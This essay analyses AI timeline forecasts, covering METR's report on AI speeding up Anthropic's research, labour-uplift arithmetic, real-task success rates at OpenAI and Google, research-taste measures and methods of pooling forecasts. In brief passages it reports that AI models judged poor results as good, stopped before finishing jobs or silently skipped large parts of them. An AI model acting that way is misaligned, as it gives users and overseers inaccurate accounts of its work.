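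Three unreleased models are important to this estimate. The Indian Express reports that they finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5, and that METR explained its own figure was higher because it included the newer models. Someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace.

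The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar argument. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for this gain, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the main part that Anthropic allowed it to publish.

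METR also analysed the scores in other ways. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR sees two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their recorded scores, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

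The difference affects forecast dates. A milestone four years away at the old pace is two years away if progress is now twice as fast, and almost three if it is 1.4 times as fast.

METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI in research, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Some of the evidence for AI's role is public. The acceleration started at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, and researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI let them try many more ideas. But the timing is weak evidence, because Anthropic was also growing very quickly that year. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. METR had ruled out only faster growth in training compute as a cause, and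 training compute is only part of a company's spending.

Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, along with METR's analysis of what might slow progress down. METR publicly concluded that it saw no evidence that algorithms, computing or data would be a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months. However, it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project.

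Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded on the day of publication. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up the company's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

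Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold at roughly two years of progress in one year, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August, the company reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

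Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated in a share-offering document that it has crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to measure, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the crossing as separate evidence.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why. As Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, researchers can speed up only the part of progress that comes from better algorithms. With growth in training compute unchanged:

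speed-up in algorithms = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) / algorithms' usual share of progress

For total progress to double, algorithms have to improve three times as fast if they normally supply half of it, or 2.5 times as fast if they supply two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and only labour increases, the labour uplift has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. For Cotra's range, that is 4x to 9x. Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She ends up with a labour uplift of around 10x, which means researchers do ten days' work in one.

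The next table repeats the first two steps for other estimates of the overall speed-up, assuming that algorithms supply half of all progress.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| 1.4x (Ord) | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| 2x (METR) | 3x | 9x |
| 3x | 5x | 25x |

Cotra points out that 10x is surprisingly close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported to METR. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because METR's range for the overall speed-up allows a labour uplift of anything from about 3x to 25x, and 12x would have fitted almost as well if the true figure were quite different. METR considered the staff's answers very weak evidence, partly because they put little effort into them. If Ord is right, the staff overestimated their uplift almost fourfold.

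### The forecast of 10 November

Five days after METR published its report, the AI Futures Project brought its forecast forward. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had been November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest of the three, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In the new forecast, all the authors thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

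Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 on the company's index is 0.72, which gives about the same figure. In the AI 2027 scenario, this speedup comes five months later. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November 2026 at less than 4%.

The group then estimated the arrival of an SAR in several ways:

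| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste, the skill of choosing and learning from experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's share of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

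The last method uses the group's model to simulate many possible histories, each with its own settings. The group discarded the histories in which AI wasn't speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026, and looked at when an SAR arrived in the rest. This is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model is basically right. But even with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one history in 25 had an acceleration that large, so the February date depends on unusual combinations of settings that nobody had much reason to examine before. The dates moved later when the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. The group tried to work out why the model had been wrong, but the results were inconclusive.

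The agreement among the other methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them depend on data from Anthropic. For example, Anthropic measured AI's share of its research tasks itself, using its own models to make the ratings. It found that by August, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none early in the year. If something unusual about Anthropic has made its recent progress look too fast, most of the dates in the table are too early.

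Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose judgement Kokotajlo had relied on in August, also changed his mind. He had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but after the report he said he had been seriously wrong.

### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks forecasters are looking at the wrong evidence. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses figures on how often AI succeeds at real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. OpenAI published its figures in September and November 2026, and Google published its own when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. At an 80% success rate, AI could do tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure generously to allow for impossible or unclear requests and for faults in the tools the AI used.

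METR's tasks can no longer measure the time horizons of the newest models, so forecasters have estimated them from the models' scores on the capability index. Those estimates are 33 times the real figure at OpenAI and 41 times the real figure at Google. The original AI 2027 scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

Much of this gap was predictable, because METR's timings come from newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff. If staff at OpenAI estimate how long a task would take someone who already knows the work, we should expect about a tenfold difference. That would account for 3.3 of the 5 doublings between the two OpenAI figures. The remaining 1.7 doublings would take between 7 months and a year at the usual rates.

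Naam's claim about growth is more damaging to short timelines. He finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or AI 2027 predicted, so the gap is widening. If that continued, the 1.7 doublings could take many years. But at a doubling time of four months, horizons should have doubled only once in that period, and one missing doubling could easily be due to chance. Researchers may also have given AI harder work as it improved, which would hold down its success rate. OpenAI's figures would be stronger evidence if they tracked the same kinds of task for a year or two.

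Kwa and colleagues at METR had already rated how messy their tasks were and found that models did worse on the messier ones, although success had improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. That similar rate is evidence against Naam's widening gap, but hardly any of METR's tasks were as messy as work inside an AI company. In a 2025 study, METR gave 18 real tasks from open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the work that METR reviewed was good enough to use without changes. The work often lacked proper tests or documentation, and the projects' automatic tests didn't check for these.

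METR's report estimated how quickly Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks, while Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google show how much real work AI can be trusted to finish, so the two don't contradict each other. METR was also told that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, and AI can be useful as an assistant without a long time horizon.

Suppose an engineer's work consists of 16-minute tasks, and AI succeeds at 80% of them. The engineer spends 2 minutes explaining each task and 2 minutes checking the result, and does the failed ones by hand:

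time per task = 2 + 2 + 0.2 × 16 = 7.2 minutes

The engineer works 2.2 times as fast, which is close to Kokotajlo's estimate of uplift in August. However, this way of working can't produce the 10x that Cotra infers. Even if explaining and checking took no time, doing a fifth of the tasks by hand would limit the speed-up to 5x. A 10x speed-up would require AI to correct most of its own failures or take on much longer tasks. Either Anthropic's internal models do this far better than OpenAI's and Google's did, or Anthropic's researchers are getting much less than 10x.

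Naam's figures are the better guide to current AI capability for forecasting the Automated Coder and SAR, because both have to work without people to catch their mistakes. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes is 9.3 doublings short of a work month. Starting in October 2026, those doublings would take until late 2029 if horizons double every four months, and until early 2032 if they double every seven. METR's report is a reason to prefer the faster rate, at least for Anthropic. An SAR in 2027 would require a much faster rate than that, or a sudden jump in reliability on real work that neither OpenAI's nor Google's figures have shown yet.

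## Giving weight to abilities that have no agreed measure

Many forecasters consider five abilities decisive, but nobody can score them well: finishing real work without supervision, research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), learning on the job, learning from little data, and originality. They are hard to score partly because experts disagree about what good work looks like. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to rate research proposals. They estimated that, before any discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

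### Who thinks each ability is a bottleneck

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a reason to put weight on research taste. When Redwood Research tried to automate small safety projects, the biggest obstacle was that models made poor choices or judged a result to be good when it wasn't. Redwood Research expects that, at the current rate, AI will need at least several more years to match the best researchers' taste. But the essay suggests that a lot of progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so AIs that are very fast engineers with mediocre taste could still speed up progress greatly.

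Halstead is less worried about taste. In the August update, he cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which suggest that Claude Opus 5 already matches human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Forecasters can also leave taste out as a separate input, as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does by treating taste and software engineering as a single skill. This doesn't skew the forecast if the two improve together, but it makes the date too early if taste lags behind.

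Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most claimed limits of current AI, but he finds it plausible that AI is weak at learning on the job and at learning from little data. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he wrote that AI might have come only a small fraction of the way to human level on both, or might be only a few years from it. He also doubted that AI needs either ability in order to speed up research. A company could make up for weak learning on the job by giving its models huge collections of files to work from and retraining them often. It might make up for the amount of data each lesson takes by combining lessons from every deployed copy of a model.

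Benson-Tilsen's doubts about near-term AGI are largely about AI's originality, and Redwood Research found some evidence to support them. On two large software projects, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research problem, it made between a few days and a little over a week of progress. It was bad at finding ideas and spent most of its time on small adjustments. OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol proved a longstanding conjecture is evidence against those doubts, although a model can check its attempts at a proof much more easily than its ideas for a research programme.

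Forecasters disagreed most openly about unclear tasks when they built the AI 2027 model. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, thought AI could take a year and a half to learn to work without outside feedback. It pointed out that AI agents in one set of tests had checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times. Lifland thought the skills needed for long projects would mostly carry over to vaguer ones, and estimated six months. But he admitted that progress on easily scored tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while its effect on real work had been smaller than he expected.

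### Listing the gaps that a benchmark leaves

Those estimates come from "benchmarks and gaps", the more elaborate of the two methods in AI 2027 and the one Lifland trusted more. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems that METR gave to people and AI. According to *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored slightly higher when both had eight.

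Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, set out the steps:

1. Estimate when AI will score 1.5 on five of the RE-Bench problems, roughly what the best person could achieve.
2. List what such an AI would still lack compared with a superhuman coder, and turn each gap into a milestone harder than the one before.
3. Estimate how many months each gap would take to close at the pace of progress in 2024, and add them up.
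4. Shorten the total to allow for AI speeding up research and for companies having better models than they have released.

The table gives each forecaster's median for each gap, in months.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests to check against | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
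| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch's total is more than twice Jurkovic's, even though its estimate for month-long tasks, which had some of the best data, is the lowest of the three. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch also roughly agrees with the other forecasters about when AI will saturate RE-Bench. So the forecasters disagreed mostly about what they couldn't measure.

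Lifland's calculation for vague instructions shows how uncertain these numbers are. He guessed that AI would fall 1 to 18 months behind if it could no longer make several attempts and keep the one with the best score. He thought this change was 5% to 50% of the way to tasks that are really hard to judge, and that the earlier milestones would already have closed 50% to 90% of the gap. Combining these guesses gave him a range of 0.8 to 45 months, with a median of 6. The distribution is so lopsided that its average is about 21 months. Adding up medians therefore makes the total look shorter than it probably is, although the group's simulation avoids this by drawing from the full ranges.

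Jurkovic compared his estimate with METR's data on messy tasks. The best models succeeded on messier tasks as often as models from 7 to 15 months earlier had on tidier ones. He expected the earlier milestones to close about half of this gap, leaving 3.5 to 7.5 months, but his final median was 3 months.

titotal found that the benchmark hardly affected the result. The group had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, which put saturation in 2026, but the simulation didn't use it. Each forecaster typed in a range of dates instead, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland replied that the curve had informed these ranges. The curve itself also depended on a guess that scores would level off at about 2.0. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have reached the required 1.5.

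Some guesses also conflicted. Lifland estimated the gap for large codebases by assuming that time horizons would be doubling every three months by then. titotal calculated that they would be doubling every 1.2 months in the superexponential version of the same simulation. titotal's main objection was that nobody can check a guess about the weaknesses of a machine that doesn't exist. Lifland and Jurkovic had defined a test for each gap, but conceded that the benchmarks for most of these tests didn't exist.

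The method assumes that the list of gaps is complete, or at least that the "anything else" row is big enough. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* thinks this assumption usually fails, because people are bad at identifying the abilities a job needs and discover more gaps once AI has closed the first ones. Someone replying to the critic accepts that chess is a warning, since people once thought that solving it would require general intelligence, but argues that with most earlier benchmarks it was clearer in advance that a perfect score would leave a long way to go.

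The critic's prediction has started to come true. In August 2026, Halstead suggested that the last obstacle to an Automated Coder might be "epistemics and alignment", roughly whether an AI judges its own work honestly and does what its users intended. The 2025 table has no row for this. Redwood Research encountered the same problem when models stopped before finishing a job or skipped large parts of it. Lifland had set aside 5.5 months, about 13% of his total, for everything he hadn't thought of, and FutureSearch had set aside 20%.

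### Borrowing a rate from other skills

The AI Futures Model estimates research taste from two things that are easier to observe. The first is how much researchers differ. The forecasters estimate how many times more valuable an experiment is when a top researcher chooses it than when a median researcher does. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave medians of 4 (Lifland and Kokotajlo) and 4.35 (Halstead). The second is how quickly AI has moved through the human range on skills that do have a measure. The forecasters assume that, as effective compute grows, taste will improve at a similar rate.

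A rough version of the calculation shows what each estimate does. Suppose a top researcher is one in a thousand, which is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and each standard deviation multiplies the value of an experiment by the same amount:

value compared with a median researcher's = 4^(standard deviations above the median / 3.1)

Each standard deviation then corresponds to a factor of about 1.6. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* suggests that a tenfold rise in effective compute moves AI up by about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession, with "huge error bars". At the 10.7-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured for 2020 to 2025, an AI would go from median to top taste in 2.5 years.

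The factor of 4 determines how much AI progress speeds up as taste improves, which affects how soon later milestones follow, but it doesn't change those 2.5 years. The date of the Superhuman AI Researcher depends more on how fast taste improves. Redwood Research's essay on software tasks suggests that taste may depend mainly on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and that pretraining progress is perhaps two to three times slower than AI progress overall. If so, the same improvement would take 5 to 7.5 years.

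When the method goes wrong, it is usually because it takes its rate of progress from skills with a long record. Those are the skills that people could score, and developers can train AI directly on anything they can score, so the rate will be too fast for a skill that nobody can score.

Tests of taste have so far given conflicting results on whether this is happening. Lifland raised his estimate of the rate from 2.1 to 2.3 because of P-Zero's evaluation, while Kokotajlo's estimate was already 3. But on *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 did little better than chance. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

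*TASTE* has only 92 pairs of proposals, so each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points. Agreement between the experts rose from 53% to 68% after they discussed their disagreements and the researchers dropped the less confident ratings. It reached 77% in the final set, which includes only pairs with a large difference in score. A commenter objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the AI used little computing power and couldn't search the web.

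The two results can both be right, because P-Zero used tasks with checkable answers and *TASTE* measures agreement with experts. If AI is good at the first kind of judgement and poor at the second, that fits the worry about borrowed rates and is also a reason to be careful with the part of the group's November forecast that extended the growth of research taste.

*LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* describes a benchmark that uses another stand-in, how quickly a paper gathers citations. This measure is objective and has plenty of data, but citations also depend on how fashionable the topic is and how famous the researchers are. A model could score well by recognising popular topics without being able to tell which experiment to run next.

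### Asking experts how far AI has come

Robin Hanson's 2012 method needs only one number from each expert. He asked people who had spent about twenty years in an area of AI what share of the distance to human ability their area had covered in that time. They typically said 5% to 10%. If progress is steady, a share converts into a date like this:

years remaining = years so far × (1 − share) / share

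At a steady pace, a share of 10% after 20 years leaves 180 years to go, and a share of 5% leaves 380. The method is useful because experts know the history of their own area well, and because a single question covers abilities nobody has defined. But steady progress is a very strong assumption. The next table shows the results if the pace has been doubling throughout and continues to do so.

| Share covered in 20 years | Steady pace | Pace doubles every 10 years | Pace doubles every 5 years |
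|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 380 years left | 39 | 21 |
| 10% | 180 | 30 | 16 |
| 20% | 80 | 20 | 11 |

If the pace of progress is steady, the wait depends almost entirely on the experts' answer. If the pace doubles every five years, raising the answer from 5% to 20% changes the date by only a decade, while the assumption about the pace can change it by centuries. Hanson's experts hadn't noticed any acceleration, but they answered in the year of AlexNet, whose success moved the whole field to deep learning.

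A share of tasks is even harder to convert into time remaining than a share of distance. If AI had taken five years to reach Crox's estimate of 2.5% of AI research tasks, Hanson's formula would put full automation 195 years away. On Davidson's curve, full automation was only about five years away at the measured growth rate. Experts can reasonably estimate the share, but the forecaster has to justify the curve separately.

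Experts also have to keep the same endpoint in mind. An expert who adds a new requirement for human-level ability each time AI masters a skill will report the same small share for decades. Forecasters who repeat the question should therefore name a milestone and ask the same people about past years as well as the present.

### Adding up a list of abilities

A forecaster can score abilities one at a time instead of asking for one overall share. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing AI with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities drawn from a theory of human intelligence. The abilities include reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each has its own tests and counts for a tenth of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing long-term memories, which is close to what Kokotajlo means by learning on the job.

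The total depends as much on the rule for combining the scores as on the scores themselves. The table compares three rules on invented results. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single low score lowers it more than it would an ordinary average.

| Scores on ten abilities | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
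| Nine at 90%, one at 10% | 82% | 72% | 10% |
| Nine at 90%, one at 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% |

A system that is fairly good at everything can have the same average score as one that forgets everything it learns. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a high total could hide a defect like this. Whether a forecast produces a date at all can depend on whether it uses the average or the minimum score. If the average kept rising at the pace it did over the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it would reach 100% in early 2029. The minimum was zero for both models, so there is no trend from which to project a date.

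Whether to use the average or the minimum depends on the milestone. An average is reasonable if strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, or if people can supply what the AI lacks. People can often do so in the case of coding uplift, because an engineer can remember the project's history while AI writes the code. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to work without human help, so a single missing ability could keep an AI from reaching that milestone, and the minimum is the safer guide. Even then, the forecaster needs to decide whether the ability is necessary. If Kokotajlo is right that large files and frequent retraining can replace learning on the job, a zero on long-term memory matters less than the minimum implies.

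The list of abilities also has to fit the milestone. A list drawn from human psychology may include abilities that a machine doesn't need and leave out ones that almost all people have, such as noticing that a job isn't finished. Weighting the abilities equally is also a judgement, though a less visible one than guessing a number of months.

### Letting an impression change a parameter

Sometimes a forecaster has only an impression that a new model is better than the measurements suggest. In the 2019 exchange about compute, one participant defended experienced researchers' impressions as a weak measure of capability. Kokotajlo had thought that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but in early 2026 he cut this to one year because of what AI Futures Project calls "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6".

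Going from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings. If the first doubling takes four months, this brings the date forward by about six months on an exponential curve and three months on the superexponential one. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved by more than a year, from late 2029 to mid-2028, so the impression probably accounts for less than half of that change. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the group added new models to its data.

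The change is legitimate if Opus 4.6 was more useful than expected from its time horizon. The target horizon is a guess about what score on METR's tasks corresponds to replacing a coding staff, so experience with a model whose score is known can inform it. If the model was impressive because it could do longer tasks, the change isn't legitimate, since its measured horizon already includes that. Opus 4.6 was also one of the new models in the data and contributed to the faster doubling time, so there is a real risk of counting it three times.

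Forecasters can test a decision to lower the target by asking whether a disappointing model would have led them to raise it. Naam's figures allow this test, because models succeeded on real tasks at OpenAI and Google far less often than their estimated horizons implied. Anyone who lowered the target because Opus 4.6 seemed better than its score should consider raising it again given these results.

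The forecaster can also express the impression as an estimate of uplift, or how much a model speeds up work. METR suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined to pin down an important parameter in its simpler model, and that rough estimates of uplift would do so much more precisely. A claim like "this model makes me twice as fast" is also much easier to test than "this model makes one year seem enough".

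An essay from Redwood Research explains a similar change of mind more fully. It puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. The estimate rose because several models in a row had beaten expectations, and AI had completed software projects in trials that would take people months. On large, easily checked software tasks, 50% time horizons now seemed about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, rather than about 4 times as previously expected. The essay also includes evidence for later dates, such as slow progress in taste.

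A probability can be turned into odds to show how strong the evidence would have to be:

strength of evidence = (0.29 / 0.71) / (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 2.3

The observations would have to be 2.3 times as likely in a world where full automation arrives by the end of 2028 as in one where it doesn't. That ratio seems reasonable for models that kept beating specific predictions. A forecaster who went from 15% to 60% after a week with a new model would need a ratio of 8.5, and a week with a model is rarely that informative.

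Careful impressions can still be badly wrong. The same essay puts time horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies at a half or a third of those on METR's suite, and reports no sign of the gap growing quickly. Naam later found 33-fold and 41-fold gaps. The comparisons use different success rates and ways of timing people, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Impressions also change when people examine them. In the discussion of the group's early 2026 update, a commenter placed his own timelines between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then corrected himself after looking at his numbers more closely and moved somewhat later. He added that his views weren't very stable. A written record makes this kind of drift visible, especially if the forecaster fills in the first two rows before trying the model. Here is an invented example:

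| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Test | 20 repairs to the forecaster's own software, chosen before the model's release |
| Expected result | The model completes 6 without help |
| Actual result | It completes 13 |
| Already in the data? | Its time horizon would explain about 9 of the 13 |
| Parameter changed | Target horizon, from 3 years to 2 |
| Effect on the date | 2 to 4 months earlier on an exponential |
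| What would reverse the change | The next model completes fewer than 9 of 20 new repairs |

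## Combining the inputs and checking the forecast

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had three ways to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive, using time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. Lifland and colleagues ran each method separately and combined the results in a mixture, with each forecaster choosing his own weights. The group gives the most weight to uplift, its preferred method.

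A mixture averages probabilities rather than dates. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% of the weight to a method that puts the milestone between 2027 and 2029, and 40% to one that puts it in the 2040s. Averaging the central dates gives 2035, which is outside both ranges. The mixture gives a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2029 and a median in mid-2029.

### Two ways to average

Suppose three methods give a 50%, 30% and 10% chance that the milestone arrives by a certain year, and the forecaster gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One option is to average the probabilities:

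0.5 × 50% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 36%

The other is to convert each probability to log-odds, average those, and convert back:

0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × (−0.85) + 0.2 × (−2.20) = −0.69, or 33%

In a 2023 review of timeline forecasts, Epoch AI used the first option for models and the second for people's judgements. Models start from rival assumptions, so each model's weight can represent the probability that its assumptions are right, and the overall probability is the weighted sum of the models' forecasts. Experienced forecasters already take many considerations into account, so it makes less sense to ask which of them has the right assumptions.

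The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds matters more when one estimate is close to 0% or 100%. If the third method gives 0.1% instead of 10%, the average of the probabilities falls to 34%, but the log-odds average falls to 16%. An estimate of 0% would bring the log-odds average down to 0%. Averaging log-odds is therefore a poor choice if an extreme estimate might come from a spreadsheet error.

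All the forecasts in a pool should also concern the same event under the same conditions. Since August, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its forecasters hadn't agreed on whether to allow for governments slowing it down. Suppose the forecast chance of reaching a milestone by 2030 is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay the milestone past 2030. The unconditional chance is then 75% of 60%, or 45%, which is the figure to pool with other unconditional forecasts.

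### How Epoch AI weighted the models

For the review, eight Epoch AI staff members judged how likely each model's assumptions and methods were to be essentially accurate. The table shows the average weight they gave each model and its forecast probability of transformative or general AI.

| Model | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 0.50 | 8% | 47% | 78% |
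| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Past jumps to faster economic growth | 0.16 | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| Count of major AI insights | 0.03 | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Simulating a whole human brain | 0.03 | 1% | 25% | 88% |
| Published average | | 8% | 27% | 54% |

The published average for 2030 equals the highest figure in its column, which can't happen in an ordinary average. Averaging the column directly gives 6%. The difference apparently arises because Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve to each forecast before averaging.

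The staff disagreed a lot about the weights. One gave Cotra's model 0.83 and another gave it 0.14. The first person's weights give a 41% chance by 2050, and the second's give 16%. For 2050, the weights affect the result more than the method of averaging does, although Epoch AI warns that the method matters more. With the average weights, switching to log-odds lowers the chance from 29% to 24%.

The pooled models had a median of 2089, while the pooled judgements had a median of 2045. The judgements came from Cotra, Karnofsky, two groups of forecasters and a survey of AI researchers. Half of the models' weight went to a report whose forecast now looks about twenty years too late, and most of the rest went to models with even later forecasts.

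### A forecast from almost no evidence

The second-highest weight went to Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, which almost completely ignore what AI can do. Davidson treats AI research as a series of attempts that have all failed so far. The method generalises Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. In a simple version, if the first attempt had a chance *p* of success and *n* attempts have failed, then:

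chance of success in the next *m* attempts = *m* / (1/*p* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

Suppose each year since 1956, when the field began, counts as one attempt. By 2020 there had been 64 failures. The chance of success in the following 16 years depends heavily on *p*:

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance between 2020 and 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's original rule) | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
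| 1 in 300 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

Laplace's rule implies that the researchers of 1956 had an even chance of succeeding within a year, so Davidson uses much lower first-year chances. He also considers counting research effort instead of years. If those 16 years contain as much research as the previous 64, the forecast in the 1-in-300 row rises from 4% to 15%.

This kind of prior was a reasonable way to limit overconfidence when nobody had good measures of AI. But it doesn't account for any differences between the AI of 2020 and the AI of 2026. In the 1-in-300 case, the chance for the next year only falls from 1 in 364 in 2020 to 1 in 370 in 2026.

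It also makes no predictions about anything short of the milestone, so a forecaster can't check it along the way. Methods that do make such predictions should gain or lose weight according to how well they did:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the method gave to what happened

Under Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the AI-driven speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report in November had less than a 4% chance. If a rival method had started with the same weight and put that chance at 20%, Kokotajlo's version would now have about 17% of the weight and the rival about 83%.

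### When agreement is worth less than it looks

In August, Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. He had guessed the parameters before calculating the results, so the agreement made him slightly more confident.

However, the three methods have a lot in common. They use the same projections of computing power and research staff. The revenue method extrapolates revenue against scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on benchmarks. A strong new model completes longer tasks, helps engineers more and attracts more customers, so all three inputs rise together. One person also chose the parameters for all three methods. The group concedes that its members may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of a simplified uplift model before choosing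 his.

Shared errors greatly reduce the benefit of using several methods. If *k* methods each have the same typical error, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

error of the average = error of one method × √((1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*)

Suppose each method is typically wrong by 24 months. The average of three independent methods is then typically wrong by 14 months. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically wrong by 22 months, so the second and third methods add very little.

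Double counting also distorts probabilities. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10%, and each of two pieces of evidence would raise that to 30% by itself. Together they justify 62% if they are independent, but only 30% if they are the same evidence in two forms.

Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that other well-known charts of a coming takeoff often rely on the same concept and data as METR's chart. If a forecaster gives equal weight to five methods, and four of them depend on METR's tasks, 80% of the weight rests on one set of tasks. It is better to divide the weight among sources of evidence first, and then among the methods that use each source.

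### Adjusting the result by hand

Most forecasters don't publish a model's output as their own view. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. The model also assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms, and he worried that data could hold back progress if developers can't fully rely on synthetic data.

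The AI 2027 model had given him a median of December 2028 for the arrival of the superhuman coder, but he had published 2030 instead. By December 2025, he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth.

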